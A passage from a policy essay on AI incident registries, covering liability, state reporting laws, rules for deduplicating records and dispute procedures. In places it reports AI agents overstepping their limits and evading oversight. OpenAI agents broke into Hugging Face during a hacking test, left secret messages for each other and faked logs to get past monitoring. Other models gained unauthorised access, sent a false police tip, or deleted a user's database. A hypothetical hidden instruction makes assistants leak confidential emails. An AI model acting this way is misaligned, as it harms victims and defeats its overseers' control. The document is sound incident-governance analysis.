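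Incident registries are better protected against invented events, most of which AIID and AIR rule out by requiring a source. But their reports are harder to check, because nobody can rerun an incident. If AIID began to accept many first-hand accounts, its two editors would face the same problem as curl without being able to test the reports as curl can.

Confidential reporting is a reasonable middle course, because the editor knows who the contributor is but the public doesn't. The editor can ask questions and notice when the same person has been wrong before. A lasting pseudonym offers some of these benefits for contributors who won't give their names even to an editor. Matias and Zhang also recommend strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, which matter for named contributors too. Kumar and colleagues, for example, disclose that their employer sells security products for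 AI agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they finished collecting data in September.

### Why developers contribute little

The developer of an AI system often has logs, engineers and user complaints that outsiders lack. McGregor explained in June 2026 why companies still contribute so little. A person who sues for damages under US tort law has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes one in writing. The company may have to hand over such records once a lawsuit begins, and the more detailed and honest they are, the more they help the person suing.

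McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar cases were pending. He notes that companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm.

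He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He advises governments to begin with security incidents. Officials and companies have shared data on software flaws for decades, and most people accept that this serves both public and private interests. Data on harmful products is more contentious. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission fought hard for the authority to publish it, which is still in dispute. Governments could add other kinds of AI incident once they had built the capacity to handle them.

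The advice to companies could make products safer, but it would do little for a shared registry. If lawyers remove whatever might create liability, the remaining engineering requirement may be something like "ask for confirmation before deleting a database", with no mention of whose database the agent deleted. Removing those details could also leave an injured person without evidence. McGregor's model is aviation, where people report failures because the purpose is to prevent the next one. But when US pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, it removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI developers have no comparable protection from lawsuits.

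Starting with security would also leave out many incidents. AIR draws heavily on security sources, yet of its 184 records that involved actual harm, 87 were failures without an attacker, such as the Replit agent that deleted its user's database. Harms such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or a lender's model discriminating by postcode would mostly be excluded too. McGregor expects governments to broaden their collections later, but warns that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly. If they do, a registry designed for security incidents may be hard to extend.

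Security incidents also carry legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report on one shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. For example, after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

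Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain underreporting, because some companies have disclosed embarrassing events. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. But companies can't report incidents they haven't detected. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't notice until late September. Detection is even harder for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should therefore extend to everyone who supplies or deploys a system.

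Disclosure by one company can also lead another to find incidents of its own. According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's announcement came after Hugging Face had published news of the intrusion. One reason developers disclose break-ins more readily than, say, harmful advice in a private conversation may be that the victim could expose them.

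The liability argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Nobody outside the companies knows how many records they have withheld, or whether lawyers, poor detection or lack of interest was responsible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. That makes sense if fear of liability is the main obstacle. Matias and Zhang's proposal to make reporting less burdensome would help even if it isn't.

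The US government has since taken roughly the route that McGregor proposed. In October, three standards and security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers cases in which an agent gets around its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses. Companies can share both kinds of case with the agencies, but doing so doesn't add them to a public registry.

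### What the law requires and what becomes public

California, New York and the European Union all require some developers to report incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules of the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty, and a code of practice adds detail. The code's deadlines depend on how severe the incident is, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

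| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | Varies with severity |
| Public information | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |

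In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Their definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or theft or alteration of them, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
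- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Members of the public can also report incidents. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, run by Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, links to a confidential portal for them and for developers. The offices in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Smaller developers of such models also have to report, but the fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

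Neither state's public records law gives access to individual reports. The yearly reports will contain anonymised, aggregated information and leave out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. An editor at AIID who reads that California reviewed three incidents in a year may therefore be unable to tell whether the database already has them. The legislature's reason for secrecy is that publication could threaten public safety or disrupt the response to an incident. That is a good reason to delay publication until a flaw is fixed, but a weaker one for keeping the reports secret indefinitely.

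### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This is easy to understand for three of the four parts of the definition, because nobody was reported dead or injured and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

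The part on deception is less clear. California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, nevertheless states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The agents left secret messages for each other and faked logs, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that this didn't show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives little guidance on how to judge that.

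The deception part may have received little attention. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing describes the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. The METR report on the faked logs also came out only in late August, after Snow had spoken. The emergency services office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true but doesn't explain why the deception part didn't apply.

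Lawmakers chose these narrow definitions. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. New York began with a broader definition. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, quotes an earlier version that included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the break-in much better. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, which brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same four parts.

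The EU's rules seem to have worked somewhat better in this case, since GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the authorities there. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

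GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would probably have covered the break-in. But editors of public registries would still learn about the next such incident from the company, the victim or the press, unless regulators also published individual reports.

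## Deciding whether two reports describe the same thing

The AI company, the victim and the press often report the same incident separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the break-in at the company to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that agents built on its own models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). An editor with both announcements had to recognise that they described the same event, even though nobody had publicly named OpenAI when the first appeared.

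To decide whether two reports describe the same thing, a registry needs a counting rule, which defines what one record represents, and a method for finding reports that belong together. The rule has to come first, because a program can estimate how similar two reports are but cannot determine whether the registry should keep one record per attack or one per victim.

### Counting flaws

The CVE list has the most precise rule, because hundreds of organisations have to apply it separately and reach the same result. Under the current CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign separate identifiers to two flaws if they are "independently fixable", meaning that a developer could repair one without repairing the other. Suppose a program miscalculates a file's size and therefore writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Correcting the calculation removes both errors, so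 the CNA should assign one identifier.

When a flaw affects several products, the CNA has to find out whether they share the faulty code. Two apps that contain the same faulty library share one identifier, but if two programmers made the same mistake independently, each app gets its own.

| Question | Yes | No | The CNA can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a developer fix the flaws independently? | Separate identifiers | One identifier | One identifier |
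| Do the affected products share the faulty code? | One identifier | Separate identifiers | Separate identifiers |

When in doubt, a CNA should combine two flaws if they are in the same product and separate them if they are in different products. A plausible reason is that flaws in one product affect the same customers, who will probably install a single update. Different products have different customers, and each group needs a warning that names its own product.

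The CVE Program (2014) previously told CNAs to merge two bugs of the same type in the same version of a product, even if the developer had written a separate patch for each. If two unconnected organisations had reported the bugs, however, each bug got its own identifier. Today's test would usually produce two identifiers in both cases, so bugs that share an identifier in an old record could have separate ones if they were reported now.

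Under the 2014 guidance, a flaw that developers had fixed and later reintroduced by accident also got a new identifier. Although it was strictly the same flaw, customers who had installed the original fix would see the old identifier and assume they were safe. They would know from a new one that they had to act again. A CVE identifier therefore represents an action somebody has to take as much as a defect in code.

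Two CNAs sometimes assign identifiers to one flaw without knowing of each other's work. To prevent this, a CNA should ask whoever requests an identifier whether she has already asked elsewhere. If a duplicate gets through, the CNA merges the two and marks the redundant identifier as rejected, with an explanation. In choosing which to keep, it should consider when each was published and how widely people use it. An older procedure, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, last updated in 2018, gives a fixed order of preference:

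1. the identifier that people refer to most, judged roughly by a web search;
2. the one that the most authoritative source uses, with the vendor ahead of coordinators and researchers;
3. the one that has been public longest;
4. the one with the lowest number.

When two identifiers turn out to describe the same flaw, the registry keeps the more widely used one, even if the other comes from a more authoritative source, because advisories, scanners and papers will still use whichever identifier is retired. The same reasoning applies to splits. If one identifier turns out to cover two flaws, it stays with the flaw that people most associate with it, and the other flaw gets a new identifier and a note linking the two.

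Two identifiers can also overlap. Suppose one covers a flaw in versions 1 to 3 of a product and another covers the same flaw in versions 3 to 5. Under the 2018 procedure, the CNA deletes version 3 from the less popular identifier. If nobody can tell whether two identifiers refer to the same flaw, both remain, with a note that they may be the same.

### Counting events

An event can't be fixed the way a vulnerability can, so an incident registry needs a different test for duplicates. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to attach a source to an existing incident if it describes the same event, even when it adds victims, corrects figures or reports a lawsuit. In their example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, so editors add the regulator's notice to the existing record.

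If the event is new, the editor considers whether it is a variant of a known one. If the system in either event is unknown, or the mechanisms differ, linking the two as related incidents is safer.

Whether editors treat a report as a variant or a new incident changes AIID's totals, because the database groups variants under the first incident instead of listing them separately. Suppose the same chatbot invents court decisions for two lawyers in different states, and both submit them to court. Editors could record one incident with a variant, but they may choose two incidents if grouping would hide different people, places or institutional responses, and they should explain the choice in a note. A researcher's count of incident numbers would therefore depend on the editor's view of what future readers will want to look up.

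Campaigns raise the same problem on a larger scale. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective, such as a wave of fake videos of one politician. They usually prefer separate records if sources independently document different victims, dates or countries. Since October 2026, their guide has also allowed a record for the campaign alongside one for an event within it that has, for example, its own victim and consequences. The editor links the two as related incidents, and one news article may support both. But editors should not create a record for every post or payment.

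When two CVE records overlap, a CNA trims one until they no longer do, which makes counts of the list more reliable. AIID keeps both overlapping records, which makes an event easier to find, but anyone counting records has to check the links first.

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has a simpler rule, with one record for each event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record however many malicious files or victims it involves. They record attackers' later use of a vulnerability separately from its disclosure only if the later event has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

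As a result, records in AIR differ widely in scale. One covers a research demonstration that people downloaded more than 30,000 times, and another covers an experiment that ran code on 16 people's machines without their consent. Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to assume that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

The July 2026 break-in shows how far the counts can diverge.

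| Registry | Records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1 | Later reports and a second victim joined the first record |
| AIR | 1 under its rule | One event or campaign gets one record |
| AIM | At least 6 | Software created new entries as coverage continued |
| CVE | 0 for the break-in, 8 for flaws patched afterwards | Identifiers stand for flaws in products |

For the AI Incident Database (AIID), Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement are clearly two reports of the same event. The editor also put the story about the Modal Labs customer in that record, but AIID's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, so a search by victim would miss the customer. The October rule would allow a separate, linked record, since the customer is a distinct victim with its own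 news coverage. Adding the customer to the list of harmed parties would solve most of the problem without increasing the number of incidents.

The same page links to one similar incident, in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites "in 53 instances". AIID also counts these as one incident.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, has two entries on the break-in besides the four listed earlier. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, reports that five platforms were affected. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), dated 27 August, appears to describe the same break-in as an accident during trials of a new feature of OpenAI's coding agent.

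At least five of the six entries are mainly about Hugging Face, so they are missed duplicates under any rule. Six entries might be defensible if each covered a different victim. Going by the OECD's summary, a registry with one record per victim would also have about five records, so a similar total could come from a sensible rule or from a failure to apply one.

CVE has no entry for the break-in, but ToolsLib (2026) counted eight CVE entries for flaws that JFrog, a software company, patched afterwards in its product Artifactory. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), an advisory on the patches from the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC, refers readers to OpenAI's account of the incident. That reference connects the patches to the break-in but doesn't establish that all eight flaws contributed to it.

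AIR would probably not give the JFrog flaws their own records, because its rule requires a record to involve something specific to AI agents. Kumar and colleagues' rule for separating flaws from attacks also assumes that a flaw becomes public before attackers use it, but here the attacks came first.

The eight identifiers and the single incident record are both useful. A company that runs JFrog's product needs to know which flaws to patch, while a regulator needs to know what happened to Hugging Face. A combined AI registry would have to hold both kinds of record and link them. If it added them together, the total of nine would mix vulnerabilities with an incident and have no clear meaning.

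### A flaw that several models share

Suppose a researcher finds that one hidden instruction makes three companies' AI assistants reveal confidential emails. Some suppliers would dispute that this is a security flaw, but if it is, the number of CVE identifiers depends on the cause. If the assistants use the same faulty software component, they share one identifier. If each company made its own mistake in handling emails, each assistant gets its own, which is also the default when the cause is unknown.

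The test is harder to apply when the flaw is in the models. Two of the companies might have started from the same open-weight model. Copying weights resembles copying a faulty library, but the CVE rule refers to shared code, so a CNA would have to decide whether weights count as code. Fixing the original model would also not repair the copies the two companies had already retrained.

Alternatively, all language models may be open to the attack because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. The 2014 guidance merged flaws that every product must have because of a common design, and the current rules have a similar provision. A single identifier covering all language models would be correct under such a rule but nearly useless to a hospital that wants to know whether its own assistant is safe.

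AIID would treat the researcher's finding as an issue, because nobody has been harmed yet. If attackers then used the trick on two hospitals that use different assistants, AIID would record two incidents. The second couldn't be a variant of the first, because variants must involve the same system, but an editor could link the two as related.

AIR's count would depend partly on how the researcher published. One coordinated advisory about all three assistants gets one record, but three separate disclosures over three months could get three. Counting this way rewards researchers who publish in small pieces, which is a good reason not to rank companies by these counts. Listing every affected product in each record would partly fix this, because readers could then count products, flaws or disclosures as needed.

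### Finding likely duplicates

Once a registry has a counting rule, it needs a way to find the records that break it. The simplest method is to compare every record with every other. A registry with *n* records has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,700 records, roughly the size of AIID, that is 1,444,150 pairs. A program that wrongly matched only 0.1% of them would produce about 1,444 false matches.

Suppose the registry contained 20 duplicate pairs and the program found them all. Only 1.4% of its 1,464 suggestions would be right. An editor who checked them would soon expect every suggestion to be wrong and might dismiss the real duplicates. At a constant error rate, the number of false suggestions grows roughly with the square of the registry's size. AIM's 19,660 or so entries make about 193 million pairs, which would produce about 193,000 false suggestions at the same rate.

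Checking each report for duplicates when it arrives is much easier than cleaning up the collection later. A new report needs only 1,700 comparisons, which at the same error rate would produce one or two false suggestions that an editor can dismiss in a few minutes.

For a clean-up, the usual solution is blocking, which means comparing only records that share something, such as a date or a company. If the 1,700 records were spread evenly over 100 months, each month would have 17 records and 136 pairs. Comparing records only within the same month would leave 13,600 pairs and about 14 false suggestions.

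The drawback is that the program never compares duplicates in different blocks. Blocking by week would have separated the AIM entries that give different July dates for the Hugging Face break-in, while blocking by month would have put them together. Neither would have grouped the August entry with them if the program had used the date of publication. Programs therefore often make several passes, for example blocking by month and then by company. AIM's software similarly saves work by checking each new event against only ten entries.

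Within a block, the program gives each pair a similarity score. One common method turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space, which is close to 1 for texts on the same subject. The program suggests a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false suggestions but leaves more duplicates undetected. Some systems use two thresholds, automatically merging pairs that score above the upper one and sending pairs that score between the two to a person.

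Similar texts may describe different events. If another Waymo car hit a child outside a different school, the two news stories might be almost identical except for the place and date. Texts filed under the same incident may also have little in common. The AIID record of the Hugging Face break-in includes an article about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives months earlier, and that article probably shares less text with the original disclosure than the two crash stories would share with each other.

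People reviewing a suggested match can check details that show whether the reports describe the same thing, such as the place, the date or the name of a court case. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to search for these details too before creating an incident. If the match is still unclear, the editor should keep the report, leave it unassigned and ask for a review.

### How well matching software works

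The clearest test on AI incidents is a July 2025 study by Russo and colleagues, which used an October 2024 AIID snapshot of 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They excluded issues, trained the models on three quarters of the reports and tested them on 475 others. For each test report, a program ranked the existing incidents by similarity, and the researchers recorded how often the correct incident was among the top three.

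| Method | Right incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25, a standard search method that compares words | 58.4% |
| BM25 with machine-generated search phrases added | 70.4% |
| Better of two models that read the report and incident together | 66.6% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

Expanding the list to ten incidents raised the best model's score only to 99.0%. The study also gives an average that rewards higher positions in the list, which implies that the right incident came first for about 94% or 95% of the reports. The model had little trouble with long descriptions. An editor using the model could expect to see the right incident in the list almost every time, if it was already in the database.

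That condition is a serious limitation, because every test report belonged to an existing incident and the program never had to recognise a new one. With 3,805 reports for 815 incidents, about one report in five must have been the first for its incident. None of the existing incidents fits such a report, but a ranking still puts one at the top. An editor in a hurry might accept it and create a false merge. To find out how often this would happen, the researchers would have to add reports of new incidents to the test and measure how well the scores separated them from the rest.

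The test may also have been easier than daily work. The training reports probably included other articles on the same incidents, so the model may have learned features of particular events. In a separate experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in chronological order. The score for the top three rose from 92.1% with the oldest fifth to 95.3% with all of them, but fell to 88.3% in between. The researchers suggest a trial in AIID's workflow, which would show whether the tool saves editors time.

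AIR relied much more on people. Kumar and colleagues linked their 602 candidates by exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. One curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Nearly a fifth of the candidates were repeats, even though the team had selected them by hand from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press. Contributors to the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), don't need to check for duplicates before submitting an event, because the curators look for them by hand.

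Reviewing every proposed link guards well against false merges, but it doesn't reveal duplicates that the program failed to propose. The 602 candidates make 180,901 pairs, too many for anyone to read. A second reviewer read all 487 finished records and might have noticed a leftover duplicate, but Kumar and colleagues don't estimate how many remain.

### What WorldCat's software adds

OCLC has used software to find duplicates in WorldCat since the 1990s. Jenny Toves, a technical manager there, wrote in a 2023 blog post that staff and trained member libraries were removing about 11,000 records a month by hand, while software removed about a million. The software, Duplicate Detection and Resolution, follows written rules that OCLC's staff revise when they find bad merges or missed duplicates. OCLC's *Unraveling the mysteries of a merge and DDR improvements* (2020) lists several such revisions,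 made mainly in response to members' feedback. One improved the matching of titles when one record used Roman numerals and the other Arabic.

Written rules miss kinds of duplicates that nobody anticipated. In 2022 OCLC's data scientists began training a machine-learning model on pairs of records that people had labelled. The model proposed possible duplicates, and cataloguers saw the two records side by side, with differences and exact matches highlighted in different colours. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the records described the same thing, and could mark the fields behind their answer.

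According to OCLC's *Leveraging machine learning technology as part of ongoing WorldCat quality measures* (2023), 336 people labelled more than 34,000 possible duplicates in four and a half months. Toves reports that the tool held 20,000 pairs and that OCLC wanted three reviews of each, so the 34,000 probably includes repeat reviews of many pairs.

Reviewers agreed completely on more than 95% of the pairs that received more than one review. This is good evidence that the question usually has a clear answer, which made the labels suitable for training. The figure doesn't support Toves's conclusion that the model was "on par with humans", because it measures how often people agreed with each other, and a model could still be wrong about pairs on which they all agreed.

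OCLC then introduced the model in stages. It began with 500,000 merges in August 2023, and the model went on to remove about 5.4 million duplicate records for printed books in English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and other languages. Before extending the model to all formats and languages, OCLC planned to test it on another 500,000 merges, limited to printed books in English, and then pause to evaluate them. It ran that test in February 2025.

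OCLC doesn't report a false-merge rate for any of these runs. If one merge in a thousand were wrong, the 5.4 million removals would include 5,400 mistakes. That many might be acceptable in a catalogue of hundreds of millions of records, particularly if staff could correct them, but cataloguers can't judge that without the rate.

An AI registry could use the same method by showing volunteers pairs of incident reports, asking whether they describe the same event, and publishing how often the volunteers agreed. Agreement would probably be lower than it was for WorldCat, which had hundreds of trained cataloguers and millions of examples. Two descriptions of a book also usually have a title, a publisher and a page count in common, while news stories about an incident may disagree on the date, the number of victims and the system involved. Editors could use the pairs on which volunteers disagreed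 to find where the counting rule was unclear.

### Which mistake costs more

A missed duplicate inflates totals and splits information between records. A reader who finds only AIM's entry of 26 July would learn the wrong date for the Hugging Face break-in and nothing about the other victims. But both records still exist, so anyone who notices the duplication can join them.

Merging reports of two different things hides one of them. If a CNA puts two separate flaws under one identifier, a customer may install the fix for one and believe both are fixed. If an AIID editor attached a report of another Waymo crash involving a child to Incident 1361, the record of the Santa Monica crash, the second child would be missing from the count, and the record might combine one crash's speed with the other's injuries. Other editors would be unlikely to notice, because the second crash would have no record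 of its own.

Many cataloguers therefore merge only when they are sure. Polaris, a library catalogue program, flags records with the same title as possible duplicates even if their authors differ. SHARE's *To Merge, Or Not To Merge?* (2025), a library consortium's guide for its members, has one main rule: "When in doubt, don't!" Cataloguers who are unsure should send the pair to the consortium's staff.

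A registry can calculate how sure editors should be before they merge two records. Let *p* be the probability that the records describe the same thing, *F* the harm from a false merge and *D* the harm from a missed duplicate. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from merging and *pD* from leaving the records apart, so merging does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *D*). If a false merge is nine times as harmful as a missed duplicate, editors should merge only when they are more than 90% sure.

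The harm from each kind of error depends on how the records are used. For a hospital checking whether its AI assistant has a known flaw, a duplicate warning is a small nuisance but a missing one could be disastrous, so *F* is far larger than *D*. For an official who uses totals to divide a budget, six records of one famous break-in may do more harm than one lost record of a minor scam. A registry with both kinds of reader could keep doubtful records separate but mark them as possible duplicates, as CNAs could do under the 2018 procedure. The hospital would then see every warning, and the official could exclude the marked records.

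### Undoing a merge

A false merge costs less if editors can reverse it easily. WorldCat, AIID and AIR differ considerably here.

OCLC's staff can see which records went into a merged WorldCat record and recover them. An ordinary library can't do this itself, and OCLC's *Is it possible to undo a merge of inappropriately merged records?* directs it to a form for reporting errors. OCLC warned in an older version of that page that some reversals might need a photocopy as proof. The merged record keeps the retired numbers in field 019, so a search for an old number still leads to the book.

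AIID has a tool for merging entities, the shared entries for companies, people, groups and AI systems that editors attach to incidents. An editor can choose two entities by hand or from a list of pairs with similar names, using an adjustable threshold. The editor then picks which one to keep and confirms a warning that the merge can't be undone. The database updates every incident that referred to the deleted entity to refer to the one kept, and redirects the old address.

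Atherton and McGregor forbid merging Waymo into Alphabet, its parent company. If an editor did so anyway, the database would list Waymo's crashes with Alphabet's other incidents, and nothing in the entity would distinguish the two groups. Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor tell anyone who discovers such a mistake to stop editing and note the affected incidents, because restoring the data may require work on the database itself. Creating a new Waymo entity to replace the old one could make matters worse. The safeguards are therefore mostly checks before the merge, such as opening both entities and comparing their incidents.

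Even correct merges change the statistics. A company's count can rise overnight when editors merge two spellings of its name, so Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

A wrong merge of two incidents in AIID should be easier to repair than a wrong merge of two entities, because the source reports remain separate documents that an editor could sort into two incidents again. The editor would still have to rewrite the descriptions and work out which incident people meant when they cited the surviving incident number.

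AIR keeps the most complete merge history. Its data include each merge decision and the record each candidate went into, so a researcher who disagrees with one of the 115 merges can reverse it in her own copy and recalculate the totals. Identifiers are permanent and never reused. Keeping this history is easy for a registry of 487 records, but AIID could do the same for its entity merges by saving a list of the incidents each one altered.

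Reversing a merge in the registry doesn't correct the copies that others have made. The Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Bibliographic Records with Multiple OCLC Numbers* gives instructions for libraries whose local catalogues contain two conflicting WorldCat numbers for one item. A cataloguer looks up one number and checks whether the other appears in field 019. If it does, OCLC has merged the records, and the cataloguer replaces the local copy with the current one. If the two numbers still belong to different WorldCat records, the library has to sort out the local record another way.

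Copies of AI incident data are spreading too. The MIT tracker relabels AIID's incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues published a cleaned collection drawn from three databases. If AIID split a record, both would keep the old version until somebody updated them. A public log of merged, split and restored identifiers would let the maintainers of these copies apply each correction automatically.

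## Settling disagreements over a record

Most people will agree that the registry should reverse a false merge once somebody has pointed it out. Other disagreements continue even after both sides have seen the same evidence.

The Santa Monica crash could produce three kinds of disagreement. Waymo and its critics could disagree about a fact, such as the car's speed. An editor could doubt that the entry should exist, since a human driver might also have hit the child. Waymo could also ask to correct the entry, which could lead to a disagreement about who may edit it. Better evidence about the crash can settle the speed, but not whether Waymo should have editing rights. Whether the entry should exist depends partly on evidence and partly on how the registry defines an incident.

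### How to object to a CVE record

The CVE list of software vulnerabilities has the most detailed procedure. Under the CVE Program's current rules, anyone may dispute a decision that a flaw exists, the assignment of an identifier or the content of a record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should first try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the dispute policy of the CVE Program (2022) applies:

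1. The objector writes to the CNA responsible for the record, with reasons and preferably evidence, such as engineering findings or the product's security policy.
2. The CNA acknowledges the objection in writing within three business days.
3. It consults the people concerned and applies the CVE rules to the objection.
4. It decides within another five business days. It may ask for more time, but the objector can go to the CNA's Root if the extension exceeds 15 business days.
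5. If the CNA accepts the objection, it changes the record. An objector who has lost, or who dislikes the change, can take the case to the Root and then to the top-level Root, which repeat the same steps.
6. The Council of Roots may then take up the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the top-level Root's decision stands.

If nobody asks for more time, each level has up to eight business days, so an objection could pass through a CNA, a Root and a top-level Root in about five weeks. Each side must give its reasons in writing.

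The procedure is weak because the first judge is often a party to the dispute. If KrakenD, the Spanish company in the earlier example, denied that a secret flaw existed, the researcher would have to send her objection to KrakenD itself. INCIBE, its Root, would be the first body without a stake in the product.

If MITRE, as CNA of last resort, publishes a record that a software maker outside the program thinks is wrong, the maker must object to MITRE, which is also a top-level Root. MITRE doesn't sell the product, so it has less at stake than a supplier, but it would still be reviewing its own decision. Only the Council of Roots could give an outside view, and it may refuse to.

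### What DISPUTED and REJECTED mean

A CVE record marked DISPUTED is still in force, but somebody has a reasonable objection to it. The CNA of last resort can publish a new record with this tag if everyone agrees that a bug exists but not that it is a vulnerability. A fix doesn't settle that question, because developers also fix harmless bugs. The CNA of last resort also adds the tag when an objection has proved valid but the responsible CNA still refuses to change the record after all appeals are over. Whoever adds the tag must explain it in the record, and program members that display CVE data must show both.

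A CNA that marks a record REJECTED withdraws it and must give a reason. The flaw may still be real, since CNAs also reject duplicates and identifiers they assigned by mistake. In December 2025, for example, a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, also affected Next.js, which is built on it. Next.js briefly had its own identifier, which its CNA rejected as a duplicate, although Next.js still needed to be patched.

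Few published records are ever rejected. For runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley searched the CVE list's change history in January 2026.

| Year in the identifier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |
| Rejected after publication | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected after being marked disputed | 17 | 82 | 18 |
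| Still disputed | 126 | 105 | 120 |

The three kinds of rejection add up to Beardsley's total for each year, so the 85 and the 18 don't seem to overlap. That makes 103 published records labelled 2025 that a CNA later rejected, or about one in 400. A company that refers to a published identifier in its own systems can therefore expect it to last.

Most records that get the disputed tag aren't rejected either. Of the 138 records labelled 2025 that had the tag at some point, 18 ended up rejected. The share was much higher for 2024, at 82 of 187, and Beardsley doesn't explain why.

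The counts are much weaker evidence of whether the records are accurate or the procedure is fair. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the procedure is tiresome, because CNAs suppress objections, or because most records are basically sound. His figures can't distinguish between these explanations. When a CNA accepts an objection and corrects the record, no tag appears, so the table omits the most successful objections. It also omits objectors who gave up.

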